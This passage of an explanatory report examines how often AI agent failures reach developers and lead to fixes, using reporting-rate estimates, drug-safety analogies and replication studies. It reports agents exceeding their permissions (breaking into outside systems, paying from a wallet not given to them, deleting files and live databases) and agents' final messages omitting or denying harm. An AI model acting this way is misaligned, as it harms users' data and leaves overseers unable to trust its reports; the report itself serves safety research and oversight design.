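Lawsuits are a harder problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report may describe what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society told Bloomberg Government that a well-designed system would reduce the risk, because a company that took part and acted on the lessons could show that it had behaved responsibly. This is a good argument for a company that has fixed the fault, but it is much less reassuring for one that has known about a fault for months and is still working on it.

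A safe harbour could also protect the second company. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed shielding developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. The objection is that too broad a shield would let a careless company escape responsibility by filing a report. A narrower version could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them sue over the accident and demand the underlying logs. The small firm could still claim its $40,000. Regulators could also attach conditions like those in ASRS, such as a short deadline and no protection for deliberate wrongdoing.

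GovAI proposes to pilot safe harbours, which seems sensible because nobody yet knows how much protection companies would need before they reported more. A pilot could compare how many reports companies filed with and without the protection, and how detailed the reports were.

### Reporting by companies that don't train models

GovAI's brief mostly concerns frontier developers. Matias and Zhang, of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, argue that a law based on the computing power used in training can't account for agents. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people deploy it. A small model with permission to delete a hospital's records could do more immediate damage than a much larger one that only answers questions.

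They would also extend reporting to companies throughout the supply chain, since developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens after release. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of a model used this way might have nothing to report, while the companies whose computers the worm reached would have most of the evidence.

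The burden would be greater here than under GovAI's proposals, because far more companies deploy agents than train frontier models. A 12-person firm can't be expected to know whether a contextual failure or a cognitive error led an agent to delete a database. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, and note that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting. They also want standards for incident reports and their analysis, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. A vendor investigating its own product, for example, may be quick to blame the customer's settings.

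A law could limit the burden by placing the duty on product developers and large deployers and letting small firms report voluntarily. A product developer that received a complaint about a deletion would have to record it in a standard form and pass it to the model provider if the model might be at fault. In the Documents-folder case, Cursor would have had to identify the model and send its developer the relevant details. The user would still have had to notice the damage and complain, but would not have had to work out which company could fix the problem.

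## Estimating the share of failures that reaches developers

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a measured reporting rate for agent incidents, meaning the share that someone reports to a party able to act on them. Vendors could count the reported incidents, but measuring the rate also requires the total number of incidents, which nobody knows.

The available figures are poor guides to the share of failures that reaches developers. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.8% of sampled actions as apparently irreversible, but users presumably wanted most of them. Company surveys cover only incidents that someone noticed, and catalogues contain only those that became public. Kumar and colleagues warn that no count in their registry estimates how often agents fail. One reason is that a malware campaign gets a single record, however many victims it had. Shaffer Shane and colleagues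 think scheming is almost certainly more common than their collection of posts suggests. They think only developers' internal monitoring data could show by how much.

### An estimate in five steps

Without a measured rate, the best option is to break the path from incident to engineer into steps, estimate each one and multiply:

*share examined = noticed × attributed × reported × usable × examined*

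The rates in this table are invented, and each applies only to the incidents that got through the step before. For example, "reported" is the share of incidents that users report, out of those where they noticed the damage and connected it to the agent. The last column shows how many of 10,000 incidents engineers would examine if that step worked perfectly and the other rates stayed the same.

| Step | Invented rate | Incidents left | Examined if this step were perfect |
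|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the damage | 60% | 6,000 | 88 |
| They connect it to the agent | 70% | 4,200 | 75 |
| They report it | 5% | 210 | 1,050 |
| The report contains usable evidence | 50% | 105 | 105 |
| An engineer examines it | 50% | about 52 | 105 |

With these figures, engineers examine about one incident in 190. Reporting has by far the most room for improvement. Perfecting the other four steps would raise the number of incidents examined to 500, less than half of what perfect reporting alone would achieve. A five-point gain in reporting, from 5% to 10%, would double the number examined, while the same gain at the first step, from 60% to 65%, would add only 8%.

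This assumes that the engineers can keep up with the reports. If they only have time for 52 cases, doubling the reports would give them a better choice of cases but wouldn't increase the number they examine.

Automatic detection would bypass the steps that depend on the user. Suppose the provider still has readable text for 40% of the 10,000 incidents, a detector finds 20% of those, and engineers examine half of what it finds. They would examine 400 incidents, nearly eight times as many as they would from user reports. Even a weak detector could bring more incidents to engineers' attention than a much better reporting form, provided the engineers could sort through its false alarms.

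The average also hides large differences between kinds of failure. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 incidents are dramatic, such as a wiped database, and users notice 90% of them, blame the agent for 90% of those and report 20% of the rest. If the last two steps stay at 50% each, about 40 of the 52 examined cases will be dramatic, and only about 12 will come from the other 9,000 incidents. An engineer who looked only at the 52 cases would conclude that most failures are dramatic, when nine out of ten are not.

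### How wide the range is

Some evidence is available on the individual steps, such as whether users notice a failure, but little of it comes from agents on users' computers. OpenAI used AI judges to examine conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and found them roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users even though they were reading the conversation, and damage in a folder they rarely open is presumably easier to miss.

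Even a technology company can find it difficult to identify the model behind an incident. Hugging Face detected and contained an AI agent in its systems in July, but according to OpenAI, it took a further investigation to establish that OpenAI's models were responsible. A firm with no security staff would be much less likely to identify the model.

The number of reports with usable evidence depends on what the recipient needs. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that reports to the Canadian and American databases were 30% complete, compared with 40% in Britain and 51% in Denmark. It also cites an American study in which 86.2% of direct reports from consumers and health professionals were complete, but that study checked only four items, including the patient's age and sex. Most agent reports would probably pass a similar test that required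 only the date and the product, but far fewer would include the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend for finding the cause.

A company can also receive good evidence and do little with it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. Another team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier.

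None of this pins down the rates, so it makes sense to try a range of them. These figures are also invented:

| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| Attributed | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Reported | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Usable evidence | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Examined | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Cases examined out of 10,000 | about 1 | about 52 | about 922 |

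The optimistic answer is about 1,000 times the pessimistic one, although none of the individual rates looks absurd. All five guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If each pair of extremes marks a 90% range on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent, the final number has a 90% range of about 5 to 180. Even this may be too narrow, because the errors probably aren't independent. For example, a firm that worries about lawsuits will be less likely to report a failure and less likely to attach the transcript.

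Reporting rates may also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, describes two opposite effects on the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, but each incident may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. The paper suggests that under-reporting is the much stronger effect. If the number of incidents doubled while the reporting rate halved, a vendor would receive as many reports as before and might conclude that nothing had changed.

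### What silence proves

Suppose a vendor's engineers go a month without examining a single case in which its agent deleted a customer's database. If each such incident reaches them independently with probability *r*, the chance that all *N* incidents stay hidden is

*(1 − r)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ʳᴺ*

This probability falls below 5% once *rN* is greater than about 3, since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. Engineers who have examined no cases can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only an expected number of incidents above about 3/*r*. In the middle example, *r* is 0.525%, so the limit is about 570 incidents. If 100 customers had lost a database that month, there would still be a 59% chance that the engineers examined none of the cases.

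The limit depends heavily on *r*, so a vendor that has no idea what its *r* is can't conclude much from receiving no reports. With the optimistic rates, receiving none would rule out more than about 33 incidents, and with the pessimistic ones, more than about 33,000. For the less dramatic failures in the earlier example, which reach engineers only 0.13% of the time, the limit would be 2,250.

A single case is also weak evidence that a problem is rare. In the middle example, one examined case gives an estimate of about 190 incidents, and the 95% upper limit rises to roughly 900.

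Because all copies of a model share its faults, a few good reports could be enough, and the same calculation shows when. In the earlier example, an error in one of every 200 attempts produced 5,000 accidents a month, and engineers would examine about 26 of them. But a fault that affected only 20 users a month would take more than two years to cause 570 incidents, the number needed for a 95% chance that an engineer had examined even one. The vendor would probably have replaced the model by then.

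The formula also assumes that incidents reach the engineers independently, which they often won't. If all of a month's deletions happen inside one bank that forbids its staff to discuss failures with vendors, the engineers will hear of none of them, whether there were five or 5,000. Conversely, a widely read post about one deletion may prompt dozens of other users to report theirs in a single week, after several months in which the engineers heard of none.

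### Estimating what two catalogues missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. Researchers can use this method, called capture–recapture, with two incident catalogues.

Suppose one catalogue lists 80 incidents and another lists 60, with 24 in both. The first catalogue therefore contains 24 of the second one's 60 incidents, or 40%. If the second is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain about 40% of the total. Its 80 incidents would then imply a total of

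*80 × 60 / 24 = 200*

The two catalogues contain 116 different incidents between them, so about 84 of the estimated 200 would be missing from both. Because the overlap is so small, chance alone makes the estimated total fairly rough, with a standard 95% range of about 150 to 245.

The method depends on matching records correctly, and accounts of the same incident can differ. Two of the catalogues described earlier gave different values and causes for the same accidental cryptocurrency transfer. If a researcher missed eight of the 24 matches, the overlap would fall to 16 and the estimate would rise to 300.

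A bigger problem is that catalogues often draw on the same press. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered 200 of them. Two editors independently choose 80 and 60 incidents from the newspapers. On average, 24 incidents will appear in both catalogues (60 × 80/200), and the formula will again give 200. That is a good estimate of how many incidents the newspapers covered, but the true total is five times as large.

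Less extreme cases have the same bias. An incident with a famous victim is more likely to enter both catalogues, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Researchers can reduce the bias by estimating totals separately for groups of similar incidents, such as those involving large companies and those involving hobbyists.

Shared sources can be hard to avoid. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. Anyone else who read those documents would find most of the same incidents, and the large overlap would make the collection look nearly complete. The list also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, which another catalogue's editor might be unable to match with their own entries.

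Capture–recapture can't count incidents that had no chance of entering either catalogue. An agent might remove a security check without anyone ever noticing, or a company might reverse an agent's deletion overnight and never mention it. A third catalogue of public incidents would miss these too.

A better pair of lists would come from sources that find incidents in different ways. For example, a cloud host could list the customers who asked it to restore data after an agent's mistake, and a product developer could list the accidents its detector found in stored sessions. A neutral organisation could match the two lists by time and customer without publishing either. Customers who restored their own data and whose sessions the developer did not store would still be missing from both.

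### Adverse drug reactions

Medical researchers have studied under-reporting for decades. Doctors and patients can report suspected adverse drug reactions to a national database, much as users can report an agent's failure to a vendor. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the number of reactions found by intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

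The median reporting rate was therefore 6%. It measures something different from the invented 5% above, because the drug studies started from all the reactions that researchers could find, including those a doctor might have missed or blamed on the illness. The equivalent figure in the agent example is 2.1%, which combines the first three steps. Replacing it with 6% raises the number of examined incidents from 52 to 150. Using the rates from the middle half of the drug studies would give between 50 and 450.

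Serious reactions weren't always reported much more often than others. In five general-practice studies, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. But in five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was also 95%. A vendor therefore shouldn't assume that it will hear about an accident just because it is serious.

Later research has found that reporting rates vary widely. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System* (2020) compared American vaccine reports with rates from a separate monitoring project. The reporting system captured 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the 2009 pandemic flu vaccine, but only 13% after ordinary flu vaccines. The condition was the same, so the difference may be due to the attention the pandemic vaccine received. An agent failure might similarly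 be more likely to be reported in the week after a new model's release than six months later.

*Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017) found an even wider range in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. For statins, which lower cholesterol, the share of expected reactions that were reported ran from about 0.01% to 44%, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs it exceeded 100%, so the expected number was too low or some reports did not describe a separate reaction. An estimate of the total number of agent incidents could easily be wrong in the same way.

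Reporting rates can depend on the setting, even for a single type of reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. Part of the gap may come from comparing one centre with a whole country, so a vendor that measured reporting at a single well-run customer might greatly overestimate the rate across all its customers.

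*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still describes the extent of under-reporting as unknown. It also notes that reports to the European database have increased, apparently in large part because people outside the health professions reported more non-serious reactions after a change in the law. An easier reporting form for agents might likewise bring in mostly minor failures, though these could be as informative as the serious ones.

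The comparison with medicine could overstate or understate how often agent failures are reported. Doctors have training and an established place to send reports, which most people who use agents lack. But an agent records its actions in detail, and a product could offer to send that record as soon as the user complained. The drug studies also provide little information about whether anyone examined the reports.

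Medicine's method for measuring the reporting rate is more useful here than its numbers. Researchers could recruit volunteers who let them check every agent session, including those that drew no complaint, and then ask the vendor which of the accidents it already knew about. If one session in 10,000 contained a serious accident, researchers would need to check about a million sessions to find 100 accidents. If the vendor knew about six of those, the estimated reporting rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 13%. That would be far more precise than any figure available now, though the volunteers might be more careful than other users or more willing to report.

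### OpenAI's search through its own logs

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how much a developer can miss even when it has the logs. Most of the incidents it has disclosed involved agents it was training or testing itself, so it had the logs and didn't need customers to report them. After announcing in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it began searching those logs for other cases.

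Two months later, OpenAI was still finding incidents. A person briefed on the matter estimated that it had found about two dozen by mid-September, and the number kept rising (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). OpenAI said the review would take months. It had notified dozens of outside organisations by late September and more than 100 by 1 October, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

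By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page described 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the four newest entries all dated from June, and that OpenAI hadn't known about three of them until August or September. In one of these, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it. The model's written reasoning included the question of whether it had permission, but OpenAI didn't discover the payment for more than two months.

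A reporting rate therefore depends on when someone calculates it. OpenAI would have counted none of those three incidents in July and all of them by October. Researchers who publish a rate should state how long after the incidents they stopped looking.

The share is hard to estimate partly because there is so much data. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, report that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face case and exchanged more than 70,000 messages in five days. They caution that the public record contains only misbehavior that someone observed and disclosed, and they don't use it to estimate how often agents misbehave.

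Organisational problems may also have slowed OpenAI's review. Reuters reported that company lawyers had discouraged the investigators from looking beyond the Hugging Face breach, though OpenAI denies that they did. If the report is right, the company may have missed other incidents because the investigators didn't look for them, and a better detector wouldn't have fixed that.

Outsiders found many of the cases first. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) describes an investigation by Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, which within days had traced OpenAI's agents to 55 websites, where they had mostly collected public data. If OpenAI published the names of the organisations it had notified, researchers could check how many of the 55 were among them. If 40 were, for example, OpenAI's list would cover about 73% of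 the affected organisations, assuming the 55 were a fair sample. They probably aren't, because an agent that makes thousands of requests to a website is easier for both OpenAI and outside investigators to find.

OpenAI would probably find similar incidents sooner now. In a statement quoted by Forlini, the company said it had extended its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluation. But that doesn't cover agents on customers' computers. Accidents there also lack some of the features that helped outsiders find OpenAI's cases, such as the traces an agent leaves in someone else's logs when it probes a government website. If an agent deletes a folder on a laptop, the only traces may be on that laptop.

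## Whether reported failures lead to fixes

It may be enough for engineers to examine one failure in 190, as in the invented example. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a fault that causes an accident in one session is present in all the others. An engineer who finds the cause of one well-documented accident can correct it for everyone, and may not need the original session, because a laboratory can set up a similar situation and run the model in it repeatedly.

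If this is right, developers should care more about the quality of reports than the number they receive. But the argument depends on a laboratory being able to reproduce the fault and on someone then fixing it.

### The home-folder deletions

In July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases without permission, according to the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, said OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found a common cause. The model had tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the path to the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, but mistakenly deleted the personal folder instead. This mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review.

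OpenAI changed Codex within days. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a version released on 16 July blocks more forms of forced deletion, whatever approval setting the user has chosen. Vaughan dates the first reports to two days earlier, though the OECD's entry is dated 12 July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also said it would steer users towards safer permission modes. According to a summary by 0dev, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse such variables and trained the model against destructive behaviour.

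A few reports therefore seem to have protected a very large number of users, but they weren't the first of their kind. In March, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) described how Codex, running GPT-5.4 with full access, had emptied a project folder and deleted files from the desktop. It called the incident "another confirmed case". The cause may have been different, but users were publicly describing similar accidents four months before the July fix.

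OpenAI also knew about the general problem, since its GPT-5.6 system card has a section on avoiding accidental destruction of data. But knowing that a model sometimes deletes data is much less useful than knowing which command goes wrong and when, and in this case OpenAI seems to have learned the specifics from users.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

The replications by Wang and colleagues are the best available test of whether a laboratory can learn from a failure it never saw. Their main example is from July 2025, when Replit's agent, which builds apps from a user's descriptions, deleted the live database of SaaStr, the community for software founders. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters, and the team had never imagined that the preview and development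 versions of the app would share one database with the live site.

The researchers used AI agents for most of the work:

1. One agent verifies the report, and another writes down its claim: what the task was, which hazard was present, what the agent did and what harm followed.
2. A third agent builds the situation offline. In the Replit case, the user asks for a repair to a broken search, and the project's test suite uses the live database. Running the tests to check the repair wipes 1,206 records.
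3. The same agent builds a matched control, in which the tests use a temporary database and everything else stays the same.
4. A model from another company reviews both versions. A scripted "reckless" agent must cause the harm in the first version and be unable to cause it in the control.
5. Each model under test works through both versions three times. Ordinary code then checks whether the records still exist, and ignores whatever the agent says it did.

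The result is a simple difference:

*effect of the hazard = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it*

Because the researchers added the hazard themselves, a clear difference from the control shows that the hazard causes the harm, at least for that model in that setting. If an agent wiped the records just as often in the control, the cause given in the report would be wrong.

Over all 108 replications, the five models' harm rates ranged from 18% to 33% with the hazard and were at most 1% without it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

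In the Replit case, the models wiped the records in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. The rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in 60 repeated runs. GPT-5.6-sol in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code had three runs each and didn't wipe them either, so most of the deletions must have come from the Gemini and DeepSeek models.

Over the whole set, however, the choice of model mattered little. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. All five models caused harm in 18 replications, and none did in 51. The argument about shared faults therefore extends beyond copies of one model, since a situation that makes one company's agent fail is quite likely to make another's fail too.

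### Signs of improvement

The five models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. The researchers then investigated the other 51 and reproduced 39, which brought the total to 89%. Of those 39, 23 needed only an older or weaker model, such as GPT-4.1-mini or Llama-3.1-8B. The 23 include the accidental $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer.

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that current models no longer make these 23 mistakes is a little too strong. Most replications had 15 runs with the hazard across the five models, and even if none of those runs caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 20%.

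They also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications, and it caused harm in 12% of runs. The five earlier models caused harm in 15% to 35% of runs on the same 63. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5.5's rate is 9% to 18%, so it may be no better than the best of the earlier models. It did avoid harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models had caused it. The comparison leaves out the other 45 replications because Anthropic's safety filter blocked 30 and a setup error removed 15.

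None of this shows that incident reports caused the improvement, since newer models are better at most things and vendors find many faults through their own testing. The researchers sent each vendor its results, but there is no proof that any vendor had read the report of a particular incident before its model stopped repeating it. The models also don't seem to have simply memorised news of the incidents. Three models could name the right incident from the opening of only 12 of the 108 replications, and those 12 produced harm about as often as the rest.

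A vendor could afford to turn every credible public report into a test and run all of them before each release. Producing a new replication costs about $3.28, including the trials on all five models, and rerunning the whole set on another model costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price.

### Warnings that name the hazard

The researchers also changed one thing at a time to see what would prevent the harm. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most consistently, so the starting failure rates are much higher than the earlier ones.

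| Change | Runs with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| A note that states the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The user repeats the rule against the action | 67% to 80% |
| A safe method is available, but the task doesn't mention it | 67% to 100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17% to 60% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | At most 62% |

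With the last kind of note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. In the Replit case, the note would warn that the tests drop the live database. Repeating a rule helped much less, probably because the agent didn't realise that running the tests would break the rule. In 164 harmful runs by two of the models, the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them an earlier tool output had shown it.

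Adding a warning is an easy fix, but someone has to know about the hazard first. A single good report could give them that knowledge when many users share the hazard, as with iCloud's placeholder files, which stand in for documents that Apple's service has moved off the computer. A report about a quirk of one company's test suite would be less useful.

### What public reports leave out

Twelve replications never reproduced the harm with any model. Seven of them involved destructive actions or cloud servers, including versions of the Kiro deletion at Amazon and the deletion at DataTalks.Club. Their reports include little about what led up to the harmful command, so the researchers had to guess. Of the 51 replications that failed at first, 11 lacked a product detail that the report had omitted. A vendor with the transcript wouldn't have to guess, so laboratory work can only partly replace evidence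 from users.

Simulation also adds uncertainty, because only ten of the replications, all of destructive actions, were also run in real products. In one of the ten, Codex and Claude Code both repeated the accident in every run, copying iCloud placeholder files as if they were the documents and then deleting the originals. In the other nine, neither product caused harm in 27 runs. The same two models did about equally well in the researchers' own harness, which is reassuring, but the other 98 replications were not compared with real products.

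### Where a fix can be made

Engineers can correct the same accident in several places, and the evidence they need differs.

| Place | Example | Evidence behind the fix | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | OpenAI rewarded a model for leaving a user's edits alone | Simulated users | Users of the new model, in any harness |
| Harness | Claude Code's auto mode blocks risky actions | Real mistakes by agents, mostly Anthropic's own | Users of that harness |
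| File system | YoloFS holds back changes until the user accepts them | Public reports guided the design | Anyone who installs it |
| Connected service | Replit separated development data from live data | One incident | Customers of that service |

Training may not need customer data. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found a user's edits, so while training GPT-5.3-Codex it had a simulated user make conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not undoing them. The model scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for the previous model, according to a copy of the results published by OwnYourAI. The later GPT-5.6 still deleted people's home folders, so training against one kind of destructive action evidently doesn't remove all the others.

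Harness fixes benefit more from real examples. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company drew on an internal log of incidents, including one in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted a project's remote branches. Anthropic had only 52 real examples of dangerous actions for measuring the classifier's miss rate, all from its own employees' sessions. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few examples, the true miss rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%.

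Anthropic later used customers' sessions to check whether the fix worked. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The data came only from accounts that had agreed to such use, which presumably excluded businesses with strict contracts. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

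In a controlled study, Anthropic's research vendor showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap is probably real, since actual users approve 97% of requests, though people may be more careful with their own files than in a paid study.

Operators of connected services can prevent damage without knowing why the agent acted. Days after the SaaStr deletion, Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the change would reach all users within weeks without their having to do anything. Replit now lets its agent read live data only through a read-only copy.

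When PocketOS lost its database, Railway already had the necessary safeguard, a 48-hour delay on deletions, but Abdelwahab explains that it covered those made in the dashboard and not those made through the API. Extending the delay to the API protects customers from mistaken deletions by any agent, including agents whose makers have never heard of the case, and by tired engineers.

### A file system that can undo an agent's work

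In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) propose a safeguard that works on the user's own machine and doesn't depend on anyone reporting failures. They first studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. The harness contributed to 218 of these cases, the model to 168 and the user to 105, and many cases involved more than one of the three. One common problem was that harnesses checked the text of commands instead of their effects on files. For example, a filter that blocks `rm` won't stop an agent from deleting the same file with a line of Python.

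The YoloFS system sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent changes or deletes something, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed, and the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive files.

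The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. With it, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these eight, a script that was supposed to tidy code also deleted documentation. The agent saw the deletions in the list of changes, restored the files and only then read the script.

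In the other three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it, and the agent considered this normal. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. The test doesn't show that a user would have, and people who approve 97% of requests may well accept a long list of changes without reading it.

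YoloFS doesn't seem to get in the way of ordinary work. Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine file tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and needed the user's attention less than half as often with it. YoloFS currently runs only on Linux, and it can't hold back changes to a remote service, so it wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database. It should catch the wrong-folder deletion described earlier if the user looks at the list. The product developer would still learn nothing, because a user who discards the deletion in time has no damage to complain about.

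### Whether vendors learn from each other

Similar accidents happen in many products. Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but let the agent do the same thing through the command line. Cursor's staff described the same gap in the Documents-folder case. In one report, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command line treats that character as shorthand for the folder. The July deletions by GPT-5.6 involved a different command but the same kind of confusion.

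Deletions of live databases follow the same pattern. In 2025, Replit separated development databases from live ones. Claude Code later deleted DataTalks.Club's live database and snapshots (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1424*), and in April 2026 Cursor's agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Replit's fix couldn't have protected either company, since neither accident involved Replit, but the general lesson of keeping agents away from live data had been public for months.

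The clearest documented case of one vendor learning from another concerns internal testing. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic began to search its own tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 runs. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic promised more monitoring of its tests and stricter checks on outside partners.

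OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw, while a misconfiguration had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet. OpenAI's disclosure still helped by giving Anthropic a reason to check its own tests, which it could do because it had all the transcripts. A vendor that heard about a competitor's accident on a customer's laptop often couldn't search its own customers' sessions this way.

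Cases in which one company's accidental deletion changed another company's product are harder to find. When Anthropic released auto mode, Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* suggested that the company probably had the outage at Amazon in mind, but noted that it hadn't cited any incident as its inspiration. OpenAI's Codex also has an automatic review mode. The two companies may have copied each other, or they may just have received the same complaints. Vendors have little reason to credit a competitor's accident, so some of this learning probably goes unreported.

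Outside testers could share lessons between vendors more reliably. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of staged attacks that auto mode had missed, then tested the improved version on others Anthropic had not seen. The share missed across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 attack scenarios on Claude Code and Codex. Both projects dealt with hostile behaviour, but testers could use Wang and colleagues' replications to test for accidents in the same way.

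### Which faults a few reports can fix

A small number of reports is most useful when the fault is common, easy to trigger and visible. In one of Wang and colleagues' replications, a cleanup script reaches the user's home folder, and GPT-5.6-luna caused the damage in all 30 repeated runs. An engineer with one good report of that accident could reproduce it within minutes and confirm the fix as quickly.

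Most of the harm in their experiment was repeatable. They took 208 harmful runs, returned to the step where each went wrong and let the same model choose again. Only 14 were rare slips, in which the model usually chose differently the second time. But the experiment was bound to find mostly common faults, because it ran most replications only three times per model. An error that occurs once in 200 attempts would appear in about 1.5% of three-run tests. Anthropic's six break-ins amounted to one in about 23,500 runs, and an engineer would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an event that rare.

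For rare faults, making the damage reversible is usually better than looking for the cause. Railway's delay works equally well whether an agent deletes a database once in ten sessions or once in ten million.

Faults tied to one setting are also difficult to fix because the vendor may be unable to recreate the setting. The failure may depend on a firm's old scripts, an unusual folder layout or something said hours earlier. In 28 of Zhong and colleagues' reports, the agent had lost the user's instructions when the harness shortened a long conversation. A vendor can improve how its harness shortens conversations, but if a firm's test suite wipes the firm's live database, only someone at the firm can separate the tests from the database.

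Silent faults may recur in every run and still go unreported. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a task from Astropy, a software library for astronomers, in which the right solution was to remove an unwanted data conversion. Claude kept the conversion and added a warning in all five of its runs, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way in all five of its own. One report could have alerted the companies behind both models, but every run produced work that looked finished, so a user might have had no reason to write one.

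Agents often make such faults harder to notice. Among the harmful runs in Wang and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136, and GPT-5.6-luna's in 18 of 49. Ordinary benchmarks may not help because, as Al Hasan and Biswas point out, they rarely measure unauthorised changes or hidden data loss. A test that compares the files before and after a task can find silent damage even if nobody complains, but only in situations its designers thought to include.
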